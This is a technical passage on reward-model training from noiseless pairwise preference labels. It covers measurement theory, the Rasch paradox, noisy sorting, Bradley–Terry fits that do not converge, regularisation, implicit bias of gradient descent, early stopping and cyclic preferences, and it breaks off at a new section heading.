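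Noiseless verdicts can test this condition. Let an answer's accuracy contribute $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$ and its style contribute $b_1$, $b_2$ or $b_3$. Suppose the labeller's verdicts show that

$$a_1 + b_2 > a_2 + b_1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_2 + b_3 > a_3 + b_2.$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides gives $a_1 + b_3 > a_3 + b_1$, which predicts the labeller's preference in a third pair of answers. Checking this prediction is the double cancellation test, and a labeller who fails it has no additive utility of this form.

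A labeller who passes might still have utilities that don't add. If one labeller values an answer at its number of points $n$, and another values it at $2^n$, they give the same verdicts, but going from nine points to ten is worth 1 to the first and 512 to the second. We can use the verdicts to refute the claim that some transformation of the utilities is additive, but we can't use them to decide whether to treat that transformation as the utility. Additivity is also a strong assumption about prose, where a tenth citation rarely helps as much as the first.

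Lotteries measure by probabilities instead of repeated items. Offer the labeller a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. A labeller who maximises expected utility is indifferent when

$$p = \frac{u(B) - u(C)}{u(A) - u(C)}.$$

If A, B and C have utilities 10, 9.9 and 0, the labeller switches between B and the gamble at $p = 0.99$. If the utilities are 10, 0.1 and 0, the switch comes at $p = 0.01$. Each noiseless comparison can halve the range containing the switch point, so ten comparisons locate B's utility between those of C and A to within about a thousandth of the distance between them. Theorem 3.12 extends this to sequential tasks. The method needs a labeller with consistent attitudes to risk. A program that counts passed tests can't evaluate a gamble between two pieces of code until someone writes a rule for gambles, and whoever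 writes that rule is choosing the distances between utilities that the method was supposed to recover.

### Rewards that are linear in known features

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that researchers can measure, such as accuracy and length. Write $\varphi(x,y)$ for the list of features and $w$ for the list of weights, so that $r(x,y) = w \cdot \varphi(x,y)$. A noiseless labeller picks A exactly when

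$$w \cdot \big(\varphi(x,A) - \varphi(x,B)\big) > 0.$$

Each label rules out every weight vector $w$ on the wrong side of a plane through the origin. With enough variety in the features, only one direction for $w$ fits all the labels. The length of $w$ remains unknown, because doubling every weight doesn't change the sign of any reward difference.

For example, a labeller might prefer a correct answer to a wrong one as long as the correct answer is less than 300 words longer. Correctness is then worth the same as 300 words of brevity. Researchers can find this exchange rate by comparing correct answers with shorter wrong ones and seeing at what length difference the labeller's preference switches. If the length differences in 100 such comparisons are spread randomly between 0 and 600 words, the labels will typically narrow the switch to a range of about 12 words. The exchange rate applies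 to every prompt, so researchers can again recover the sizes of reward gaps, up to a single scale factor for the whole data set.

In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which works with noiseless labels but also tolerates noise. It chooses the weights, up to scale, that agree with the most labels. It doesn't assume that the noise follows a logistic or normal distribution, and the amount of noise may vary from pair to pair. The labeller only has to pick the response with the higher reward more often than not, which a noiseless labeller always does.

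In exchange for this generality, the estimator converges more slowly than the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*. They find conditions under which a smooth, strictly concave criterion can replace the count of correct verdicts and restore the usual rate, but call those conditions nontrivial. The standard result also needs at least one feature that varies continuously over a wide range. If the answers in the example differed in length only by multiples of 200 words, the verdicts would show only that correctness is worth between 200 and 400 words, however many were collected. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026) show in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* that discrete features cause a problem beyond this unavoidable imprecision.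 As the data grow, classical estimators, including Manski's, converge to a set drawn at random from a finite collection instead of settling on one answer.

A reward model's output layer is typically linear in the features the layers below it compute. If those features stay fixed and separate the answers well, the result about directions applies. If training can also change the features, a flexible enough model can represent both $u$ and any increasing transformation of it, so the labels again determine only the order of the answers.

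### One-bit measurement and useful noise

Engineers face a similar problem when a cheap sensor records only whether a reading is positive or negative. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, a 2014 paper, studies this problem for signals with few nonzero components, where each reading mixes the components. Several methods provably recover the signal's direction from the signs alone, but the signs contain no information about its magnitude. Adding a random offset, called dither, before the sensor takes the sign makes the magnitude recoverable.

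A reward gap $\Delta$ shows how this works. Let the offset $\tau$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is larger than the gap. Then

$$P(\Delta + \tau > 0) = \frac{\lambda + \Delta}{2\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \lambda(2P - 1).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the sign is positive 50.5% of the time for a gap of 0.1 and 99.5% of the time for a gap of 9.9. The offset must be added before the comparison, because randomly flipping the labels afterwards doesn't help.

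Unlike a human labeller's noise, dither is designed by engineers, and *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) points out that they know every offset when they reconstruct the signal. The offsets don't have to be random either. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) describes adjusting the sensor's threshold as another well-established way to find magnitudes. Recovering magnitudes therefore doesn't require noise. A bare comparison shows only whether the gap is above zero, so finding its size requires other thresholds, which either noise or deliberate offsets can provide.

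Ordinary noise in the labels can make the sizes of rewards recoverable if its distribution is known. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies tables of hidden ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item, when only likes and dislikes are observed. It assumes that a few underlying factors explain the table. In the simplest case, each rating is a number for the user times a number for the item. If two users have numbers 1 and 2 and two items have numbers 3 and −1, the ratings are 3 and −1 for the first user and 6 and −2 for the second. Changing the users' numbers to 5 and 1 and the items' numbers to 1 and −8 gives ratings of 5 and −40 for the first user and 1 and −8 for the second. The signs, and therefore the likes and dislikes, stay the same, although one table is not a multiple of the other. Davenport and colleagues therefore conclude that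 the ratings can't be recovered without noise, even if every like and dislike is observed and the overall scale is known.

With suitable noise, the chance of a like depends on the size of the rating, which makes the problem solvable. Davenport and colleagues prove that recovery can sometimes be as accurate as it would be from the unrounded ratings. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) notes that the method's main limitation is that it requires knowing the noise distribution. Too much noise also makes recovery worse. In simulations on a 1,000-by-1,000 table, *A Majorization-Minimization Gauss-Newton Method for 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2023) found that every method tested had large relative errors when the noise was very low or very high.

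### The Rasch paradox

Psychologists have argued for years over whether removing error can reduce distances to an order. The dispute concerns Georg Rasch's 1960 model of test answers, in which a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - \delta)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person competing against a question. *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling* discusses a formal equivalence, derived in 1978, between Rasch's model and Thurstone's Case V with logistic noise.

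The error-free counterpart of the Rasch model is a Guttman scale, on which people answer an item correctly whenever their ability exceeds its difficulty. In the standard contrast, given in *Measurement and Mind*, the Rasch model fixes abilities and difficulties on an interval scale, while a Guttman scale fixes them only up to an increasing function. Eliminating all error would therefore lower the level of measurement from interval to ordinal, although people normally expect a more accurate instrument to measure better.

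The psychologist Joel Michell thinks the problem is real and damaging. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), he observes that without random error a correct answer would show only that the person's ability at least matches the question's difficulty, so all the quantitative information must come from the assumed distribution of the error. Psychometricians, he writes, "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least". The error reflects true distances if ability is a quantity and the assumed distribution is correct, but if ability is only an order, the model produces distances that don't exist.

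Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend the models. They say few if any psychological tests satisfy Guttman's strict pattern, so a realistic model has to include error. They also argue that assuming an underlying quantity to explain the answers is ordinary scientific practice, since researchers check the resulting model against data and often reject it. They concede that these checks never examine the assumption of quantity separately from the other assumptions. Michell replies that when a model fits badly, psychometricians discard questions or doubt other assumptions, but never doubt that ability is a quantity. He would test that directly with double cancellation and related conditions.

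Andrew Kyngdon made the related objection that the Rasch model doesn't map relations between real objects onto numbers at all. Borsboom and Zand Scholten replied in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008). They agree that fitting the model doesn't automatically achieve measurement in this sense, but argue that it could in principle, depending on what counts as an empirical relation, which they regard as an unsettled philosophical question.

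Others deny that there is a paradox. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, argue that it comes from confusing formal models, ideas about how people answer questions, and actual data. But Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, argues that the paradox is real.

*Measurement and Mind* adds a simulation that starts with perfect Guttman data for 1,000 people and ten questions, then mixes in random answers in steps of 5%. A standard test rejects the Rasch model when up to about 35% of the data are random, but finds no misfit from about 65% upwards. This supports Michell's point that a good fit isn't evidence of an interval scale. It is weaker evidence that error makes a scale look like an interval one, because pure coin tosses fit the Rasch model exactly when all abilities and difficulties are equal, and heavy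 noise makes any departure from the model harder to detect.

For reward models, the paradox is easiest to resolve when the labeller is a gold model. Removing the noise from its labels removes the evidence about the distances between its scores but doesn't change the scores themselves. Michell's doubt applies more strongly to an AI judge, which may have no definite margins. If it has none, adding noise to its verdicts and fitting a logistic curve would produce reward gaps that reflect only the curve.

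### Fewer comparisons to learn the order

Noise makes the order harder to find. Sorting $n$ items with a noiseless labeller takes about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons when $n$ is large, or roughly 10,000 for a thousand responses. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, work out the cost when the labeller gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, independently each time. The number of comparisons grows by the factor

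$$\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Here $I(p)$ is the information, in bits, that one noisy answer can carry. Gu and Xu prove that, for large $n$, this many comparisons are necessary and sufficient for the chance of a mistake anywhere in the order to vanish.

| Wrong answers | Cost relative to no noise | Comparisons for 1,000 responses |
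|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1.24 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 2.28 | 23,000 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 104,000 |
| 40% | 43 | 428,000 |

These figures assume the same known error rate for every pair. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) surveys algorithms that work when the rates are unknown and may vary between pairs. Even if the rates are equal, these algorithms need more comparisons, with guarantees ranging from about $n \log n\,(\log\log n)^3$ to more than $n^3 \log n$. Under the Bradley–Terry model the rates do vary, and the pairs with the closest utilities need the most comparisons. With utilities of 10 and 9.9 and a noise scale of 1, a majority vote needs about 1,100 comparisons to pick the better answer with 95% probability, while a noiseless labeller needs one.

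An efficient sort chooses each pair based on earlier answers, but many preference data sets contain pairs chosen in advance. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) studies the case where pairs are chosen at random and only a small fraction of them are compared. Exact sorting is then impossible even without noise, because only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in the true order ranks higher. If a noiseless labeller judged a random tenth of all the pairs among a thousand responses, the rough order would be clear, but about 900 of the 999 neighbouring pairs would remain undecided.

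## What training does when the labels never conflict

A noiseless labeller's choices determine at most the order of the answers, but a trained reward model gives each answer a specific score, such as 4.1 for one and 1.3 for another. In the standard fit, the size of the gap between scores comes from the details of training and the developers' choice of pairs.

### A loss that never stops falling

Suppose the labeller prefers A, "Canberra", to B, the wordier answer. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of A, the loss and its slope are

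$$\ell(\Delta) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big), \qquad \ell'(\Delta) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

The slope is negative at every gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, and no finite gap is best.

A single contrary label makes the best gap finite. If the labeller picks A nine times out of ten, the total loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Beyond that point, the loss on the one contrary label rises faster than the combined loss on the other nine falls. With 999 wins out of 1,000, the best gap is 6.9. With 1,000 out of 1,000, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best.

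In practice training ends after a finite number of steps, and the gap is wherever it has got to by then. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the two scores directly, starting from equality, with learning rate $\eta$. Each step raises A's score by $\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ and lowers B's by the same amount. If we treat the steps as continuous, the gap after $t$ steps satisfies

$$\Delta + e^{\Delta} = 1 + 2\eta t.$$

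With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Steps | Reward gap | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 99.95% |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 99.995% |

Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the gap. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps adds about 0.7. If we replace B, the wordy answer, with the wrong answer "Sydney", the label and the calculation stay the same, so "Sydney" ends up exactly as far behind as B did.

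### Ford's condition

A Bradley–Terry fit to many items has finite best scores exactly when, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that we can follow arrows from any item to any other. Lester Ford worked out this condition in 1957, and Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, also credit Zermelo's 1929 paper with the result.

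To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the answers in one group have been compared with the others and never lost. Adding 1 to every score in the winning group leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and widens every gap between the groups in the direction the labels favour. This lowers the loss, and repeating it lowers the loss again, without end. A strict order fails the condition wherever we split the ranking, because the top answer has never lost to the rest, nor have the top two, and so on down the list. Every gap between neighbours can therefore grow without limit.

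The same problem arises in ranking sports teams. The Detroit Lions won no games in the 2008 American football season, so the standard fit would send their score to minus infinity. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, avoids this by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ of fictitious wins in each direction to every pair that has played. In one of his examples, team 1 beats team 2 in two games out of three and beats team 4 in their only game. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks from 2 to 0.001, the fitted gap between teams 1 and 2 settles at 0.69, the log-odds of two wins to one. The gap between teams 1 and 4 grows from 0.4 to 6.9 and would keep growing, because it equals $\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which depends only on $\varepsilon$. Yan shows that in an older version of the method, which also adds fictitious wins to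 pairs that never met, the choice of $\varepsilon$ can change the ranking. Team 2 ranks ahead of team 4 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and behind it when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, connect Ford's condition to separation, a familiar problem in logistic regression. Separation is complete when some setting of the model reproduces every observed outcome. The best fit would then give each outcome a probability of 1, which requires infinite scores. In quasi-complete separation, only some of the gaps between scores diverge. If A and B trade wins but both always beat C, the fitted gap between A and B is finite, but the gap between either of them and C is infinite. Butler and Whelan also warn that when fitting software reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the scores have no finite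 estimate.

A noiseless labeller with a consistent order always produces complete separation. But in a typical reward-model data set, most responses appear in only one comparison, so Ford's condition fails for noisy labellers too. A fit is still possible because one network scores every response, and Sun and colleagues point out that the classical theory does not carry over directly for this reason. The relevant question is whether some setting of the network's weights reproduces all the labels. People who contradict each other on similar pairs can rule this out, unless the network is flexible enough to memorise the individual pairs. A noiseless labeller whose order the network can represent never rules it out, however much data the developers collect.

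### Three answers and a penalty

Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, called weight decay, which makes the best fit finite. A small example shows what the penalty contributes. Suppose the labeller compares each pair of A, B and C once and ranks A over B over C. Let the scores be $a$, $b$ and $c$, and minimise

$$-\log\sigma(a-b) - \log\sigma(b-c) - \log\sigma(a-c) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a^2+b^2+c^2\big).$$

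This function is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. Replacing $(a,b,c)$ with $(-c,-b,-a)$ leaves its value unchanged, so the minimum must be its own mirror image. This forces $b = 0$ and $c = -a$. Writing $d$ for $a$ and setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$\sigma(-d) + \sigma(-2d) = \lambda d.$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Scores of A, B, C | A beats B | A beats C |
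|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76, 0, −1.76 | 85% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 3.39, 0, −3.39 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 5.25, 0, −5.25 | 99.5% | 99.997% |

The labels are the same in every row, and only one number in a configuration file changes. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the labeller has mild preferences, while someone who saw only the last might conclude that the labeller is nearly certain. The model scores B exactly halfway between A and C whether the labeller's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9.9 and 0 or 10, 0.1 and 0.

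The midpoint isn't a measurement either, because it depends on which pairs are compared and how often. With $\lambda = 0.1$, if the data set compares A with B ten times and each of the other two pairs once, the gap between A and B grows to 3.6 and the gap between B and C shrinks to 1.4. Repeating the comparison of B with C instead would reverse the two numbers. If the labeller also ranks a fourth answer between A and B, and compares all six pairs once, the gap between A and B becomes 3.0 and the gap between B and C becomes 1.6. Adding an answer between two others pushes their scores apart, so the fitted scores partly reflect how many answers fall in each part of the ranking.

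Developers use this calculation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) groups a software-writing agent's attempts at a task by outcome, compares attempts within each group in pairs, and fits a weighted Bradley–Terry model with a squared penalty. In a group of three, all three pairs are compared, as in the example. If the verdicts rank the attempts without conflict and carry equal weight, the middle attempt scores halfway between the other two. Larger groups can use a tournament-style schedule that skips some pairs, such as 20 comparisons instead of 28 for eight attempts. The schedule then also affects the distances between scores.

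A prior distribution can serve the same purpose as a penalty on scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of the Bradley–Terry loss. It adds a term that penalizes the model for departing from a prior, and proves that the best fit is then unique and finite. When the labels never conflict, the prior determines the size of the gap between scores.

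### Where gradient descent goes without a penalty

Suppose again that the reward is linear in fixed features, $r(x,y) = w\cdot\varphi(x,y)$. For the $n$th comparison, let $z_n$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, so the reward gap is $w \cdot z_n$. The labels are separable if some $w$ makes all the gaps positive.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent then does with no penalty at all. The loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and after $t$ steps

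$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot z_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin solution, which means that among weight vectors of a given length, the one in the direction of $\hat{w}$ makes the smallest gap in the data as large as possible.

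This happens because each comparison contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-w\cdot z_n}$ once its gap is large. As the weights grow, comparisons with wide gaps lose almost all their influence, and those with the narrowest gaps determine how the weights change. The narrowest gaps end up nearly equal, at about $\log t$, whatever the labeller's utility differences were.

Take the labeller from the previous section who treats correctness as worth 300 words of brevity, and let the data set contain only two comparisons. In the first, a correct answer beats a wrong one that is 100 words shorter. In the second, both answers are correct and the shorter one wins. The maximum-margin solution gives both comparisons the same gap, so the exchange rate it implies depends on how much shorter the second winner is:

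| Second winner is shorter by | True utility differences (100 words = 1) | Fitted worth of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2 and 1 | 200 words |
| 200 words | 2 and 2 | 300 words |
| 400 words | 2 and 4 | 500 words |

Only the middle data set gives the right exchange rate, and only by luck. More comparisons near the labeller's switching point would correct the exchange rate in the others, but the overall scale would still grow like $\log t$.

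The direction of the weights converges slowly. Its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, finds that the two directions roughly align much sooner. In two small simulations, the direction levelled off early while the length of the weights kept growing slowly. In a linear reward model, the relative sizes of the reward gaps can therefore roughly settle while their common scale is still changing.

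Step size, loss function and optimiser also affect the result. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction much faster with larger steps that compensate for the shrinking gradients. On a single pair, steps of constant length would make the gap grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its logarithm. Nacson and colleagues also note that the hinge loss, which falls to zero once the gap passes a chosen margin, typically leads to a finite solution that depends on the starting point. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent. Bao lists later work showing that Adam and AdamW, both widely used for language models, typically maximise the margin under a different measure of the weights' length.

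### What carries over to neural reward models

A network also has no finite best fit, because once its scores reproduce every label, doubling the weights of its output layer doubles every gap between them and lowers the loss. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) justifies fitting a probabilistic preference model to deterministic labels on the grounds that scaling up the reward brings the model's probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as needed.

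The maximum-margin result applies only partly to reward models, because it assumes fixed features and training a reward model changes the features as well as the output layer. Nacson and colleagues extend the result to deep linear networks, which stack several layers but still compute a linear function, provided that the loss goes to zero and the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. Bao lists extensions to some nonlinear networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models. These results describe the limit of very long training. Reward model training may pass over the data only once or a few times, so the model's gaps depend heavily on its starting weights and on when training stops.

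To find where the growth takes place, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 51,200 comparisons, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold labeller. The score is the product of the output layer's weights and the hidden state, the list of numbers that the rest of the network computes for a response. The length of the output weights stayed at about 1 throughout training. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept growing, and a minority of pairs moved much further apart than the rest.

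Hong and colleagues explain this with the gradient for the output weights, whose size is

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big\|h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\|,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. Early in training the two hidden states are close together, and later $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is small, so the output weights never move far. The network widens the gaps by pushing the hidden states apart instead.

By the same formula, a single gradient step on the output weights widens a pair's own gap by $\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\|h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\|^2$. At the same $\Delta$, a pair whose hidden states are twice as far apart therefore gets four times the boost, even if the labeller would care less about it. For example, two proofs that differ by one wrong sign may get a smaller boost than two sound proofs in different styles, because their hidden states may be more similar. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) calls this effect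 representation distance bias and proposes a normalised loss, NormBT, to counter it.

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the square of the average reward in each training batch. They report less variation in the lengths of the hidden states and better accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses. The penalty pushes the average reward towards zero, but it doesn't limit the gap between the winning and losing responses. A winner at 50 and a loser at −50 average to zero, just as 1 and −1 do. If the labels are separable and the model is flexible enough to centre its scores, there is still no finite best fit.

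### Stopping early

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights at each step of gradient descent with the weights that minimise the loss under a corresponding squared penalty, whose strength is one divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, the two weight vectors differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. In the single-pair example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give a gap of 2.9, and the corresponding penalty of 0.1 gives a gap of 2.1.

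Most of Wu and colleagues' results concern noisy labels and a model with more parameters than examples. Such a model can reproduce even the noisy labels without error, so its weights diverge if training continues. Its expected loss on new data then grows without limit, and its probabilities stay wrong by a fixed amount. With the right stopping time, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. For a noisy labeller, then, there is a correct scale, and early stopping can find it. (The theorems choose the stopping time with knowledge of the true weights, which a developer doesn't have.)

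For a noiseless labeller, the true probabilities are 0 and 1, so the correct scale is infinite. A developer who stops training when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest will still get a finite scale, but it reflects how accurately the reward model predicts the labeller's verdicts. Suppose a reward model predicts 90% of held-out verdicts correctly, with reward gaps of about equal size. The held-out loss is lowest when those gaps are $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If better training data raise the accuracy to 99%, the best gap rises to 4.6, even though the labeller's preferences are no stronger.

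The scale can also be set separately from the rest of the fit. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits a classifier's loss into a calibration error, which simple rescaling can reduce, and a refinement error, which reflects how well the classifier tells the classes apart. The two errors can be lowest at different amounts of regularisation. The paper recommends training until the refinement error is lowest and then adjusting the probabilities. In one example, its mathematical model predicts that this lowers the loss by 2%. For a reward model fitted to noiseless labels, the adjustment would again match the size of the reward gaps to the model's own error rate.

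Two teams could therefore train on identical labels and get reward gaps that differ several-fold because they chose a different weight decay, learning rate or number of steps. If their data sets contain different pairs, the relative sizes of the gaps can differ too.

### Whether smoothness supplies the missing strength

A neural network's scores change gradually with the content of the answers, so fitting one pair also affects the scores of others. If the network has learned that an answer with a large factual error loses to one with a small error, and that the small error loses to none, it may place the three answers at sensible distances. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *ResponseRank*, accepting that hard labels could in principle push the gaps to infinity. They say that inductive biases, especially the smoothness of neural networks, yield "finite, meaningful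 utility differences".

They also tested this in 100 trials. In each trial, they created items with 20 random attributes and used a randomly initialised neural network to assign their utilities. In one condition, the labels always favoured the item with the higher utility. They trained a smaller network on 50 such comparisons for 200 steps, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss and some weight decay. They scored the result with the Pearson distance correlation, which correlates the sizes of the true and fitted utility differences across random pairs of items. It does not depend on the overall scale. It is 1 if the fitted differences are proportional to the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated.

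The correlation was clearly above zero in every condition, including the one with noiseless labels, so the relative sizes of the fitted gaps carried some information about the true ones. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, which also uses simulated response times as a sign of preference strength, did better. Its lead was largest with noiseless labels, where the response times were also cleanest. They describe the information in the standard fit as indirect and say it can be "weak, noisy, or highly contingent" on the model and data.

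A positive correlation doesn't show that the fit recovered anything beyond the order of the items, because the order alone can produce one. Suppose the true utilities follow a normal distribution and we score each item by its percentile, which depends only on its rank. The Pearson distance correlation is then 0.94. If the utilities follow an exponential distribution, where a few items are far better than the rest, it is still 0.71. The extra answer in the three-answer example shows how a Bradley–Terry fit can come to resemble a ranking.

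Replacing every utility $u$ in the experiment with $e^{2u}$ changes no noiseless label, so the same training run produces the same reward model. If the model's reward gaps matched the differences in $u$ perfectly and $u$ followed a standard normal distribution, the correlation between those gaps and the differences in $e^{2u}$ would be only 0.24. The rest of the agreement must therefore come from something other than the labels. Training favours whichever set of utilities is simpler for the network to represent, and the true utilities in this experiment came from a network much like the one being trained.

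Smoothness thus works as an assumption about the labeller, sometimes a reasonable one. If a judge weighs correctness against length the same way across thousands of prompts, a smooth model can learn that trade-off and apply it to new prompts. The assumption is weakest where a small change in the text makes a large difference in value, as with a wrong digit in a dose of medicine. It also doesn't determine the common scale of the gaps, which still depends on when training stops.

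Results from other experiments are mixed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared learned rewards with the true reward in a simulated feeding task with distracting features, using a distance that ignores differences of scale. On behaviour like that in the training comparisons, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free labels, as we would expect if the noise carried information about preference strength. On behaviour that arose during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from error-free labels was closer. The paper's interpretation is that the reward learned from noisy labels mimicked the true reward on familiar data without capturing what the true reward depended on.

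Experiments with gold models could show whether a language reward model learns more than the order of responses, because researchers can compare the fitted gaps with the true ones. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with their gold model by accuracy and Kendall's tau, which both depend only on order. Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling trend with noiseless labels as with noisy ones, although the noise reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. This suggests their trend doesn't depend on labels that convey strength of preference, but it doesn't show whether the fitted gaps match the gold ones. A direct test would correlate the two sets of gaps, then replace the gold scores with their percentiles and repeat the calculation. If the fitted gaps matched the percentile gaps just as well, there would be no reason to think the reward model had learned more than the order.

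## When no score can reproduce the rule

Training on a noiseless labeller's verdicts pushes the reward gaps towards infinity only if some setting of the reward model reproduces every verdict. There may be no such setting, either because the labeller relies on something the reward model can't detect or because it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The best fit can then have finite gaps even though the labeller always gives the same verdict on the same pair, and these gaps look just like those fitted to a noisy labeller with mild preferences.

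### The closest fit the formula allows

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the standard loss does with any labeller, noisy or not. For a single prompt, let $n_{AB}$ be the share of comparisons that involve A and B, and let $q_{AB}$ be the probability that the labeller prefers A. With unlimited data, the average loss is

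$$C + \sum_{\{A,B\}} n_{AB}\, D\big(q_{AB}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad D(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D$ is zero when the model's probability $p$ equals the labeller's probability $q$, and it grows as they move apart. Training therefore moves the model toward the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the labeller's, with more weight on pairs that developers compare more often. Statisticians call this a projection.

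The projection can match the labeller exactly only if there is a positive number $h$ for each response such that

$$\frac{q_{AB}}{1-q_{AB}} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

for every pair in the data. (The matching score is $\log h$.) A noiseless labeller never meets this condition, because its odds are zero or infinite, and the ratio of two positive numbers is neither. If some scores put every pair in the right order, the fit can still come as close as we like by widening the gaps. If no scores do, at least some of the gaps stop at a finite size.

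Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r_A$ to zero shows where they stop:

$$\sum_B n_{AB}\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) = \sum_B n_{AB}\,q_{AB}.$$

For every response, the number of wins the model predicts must equal the number of wins in the data. Very different labellers can produce the same win totals, and the model then learns the same scores from their labels.

Pukdee and colleagues demonstrate this with 16 items that serve as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network that assigns the true scores. One labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula. They build a second labeller by adding up to 20 cycles per prompt to the first labeller's preferences. Each cycle gives response A some extra wins over B, B the same number over C, and C the same number over A, so no response's total wins change.

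| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in scores, Bradley–Terry labeller | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error in scores, labeller with cycles | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Error in win probabilities, Bradley–Terry labeller | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Error in win probabilities, labeller with cycles | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The fitted scores approach the same target in both cases. The win probabilities stay less accurate for the labeller with cycles, and more data can't fix this because no scores match its preferences. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which labeller produced them.

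According to the same work, the model's formula holds exactly if, for each prompt, the process that generates the data draws the winning and losing responses independently of each other. A fixed rule breaks this condition if two compared responses, A and B, each win some comparisons and lose others. Independent draws would sometimes produce A over B and sometimes B over A, but a fixed rule always picks the same winner from the pair. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition also fails when developers make the better response by editing the worse one.

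### Features the reward model can't see

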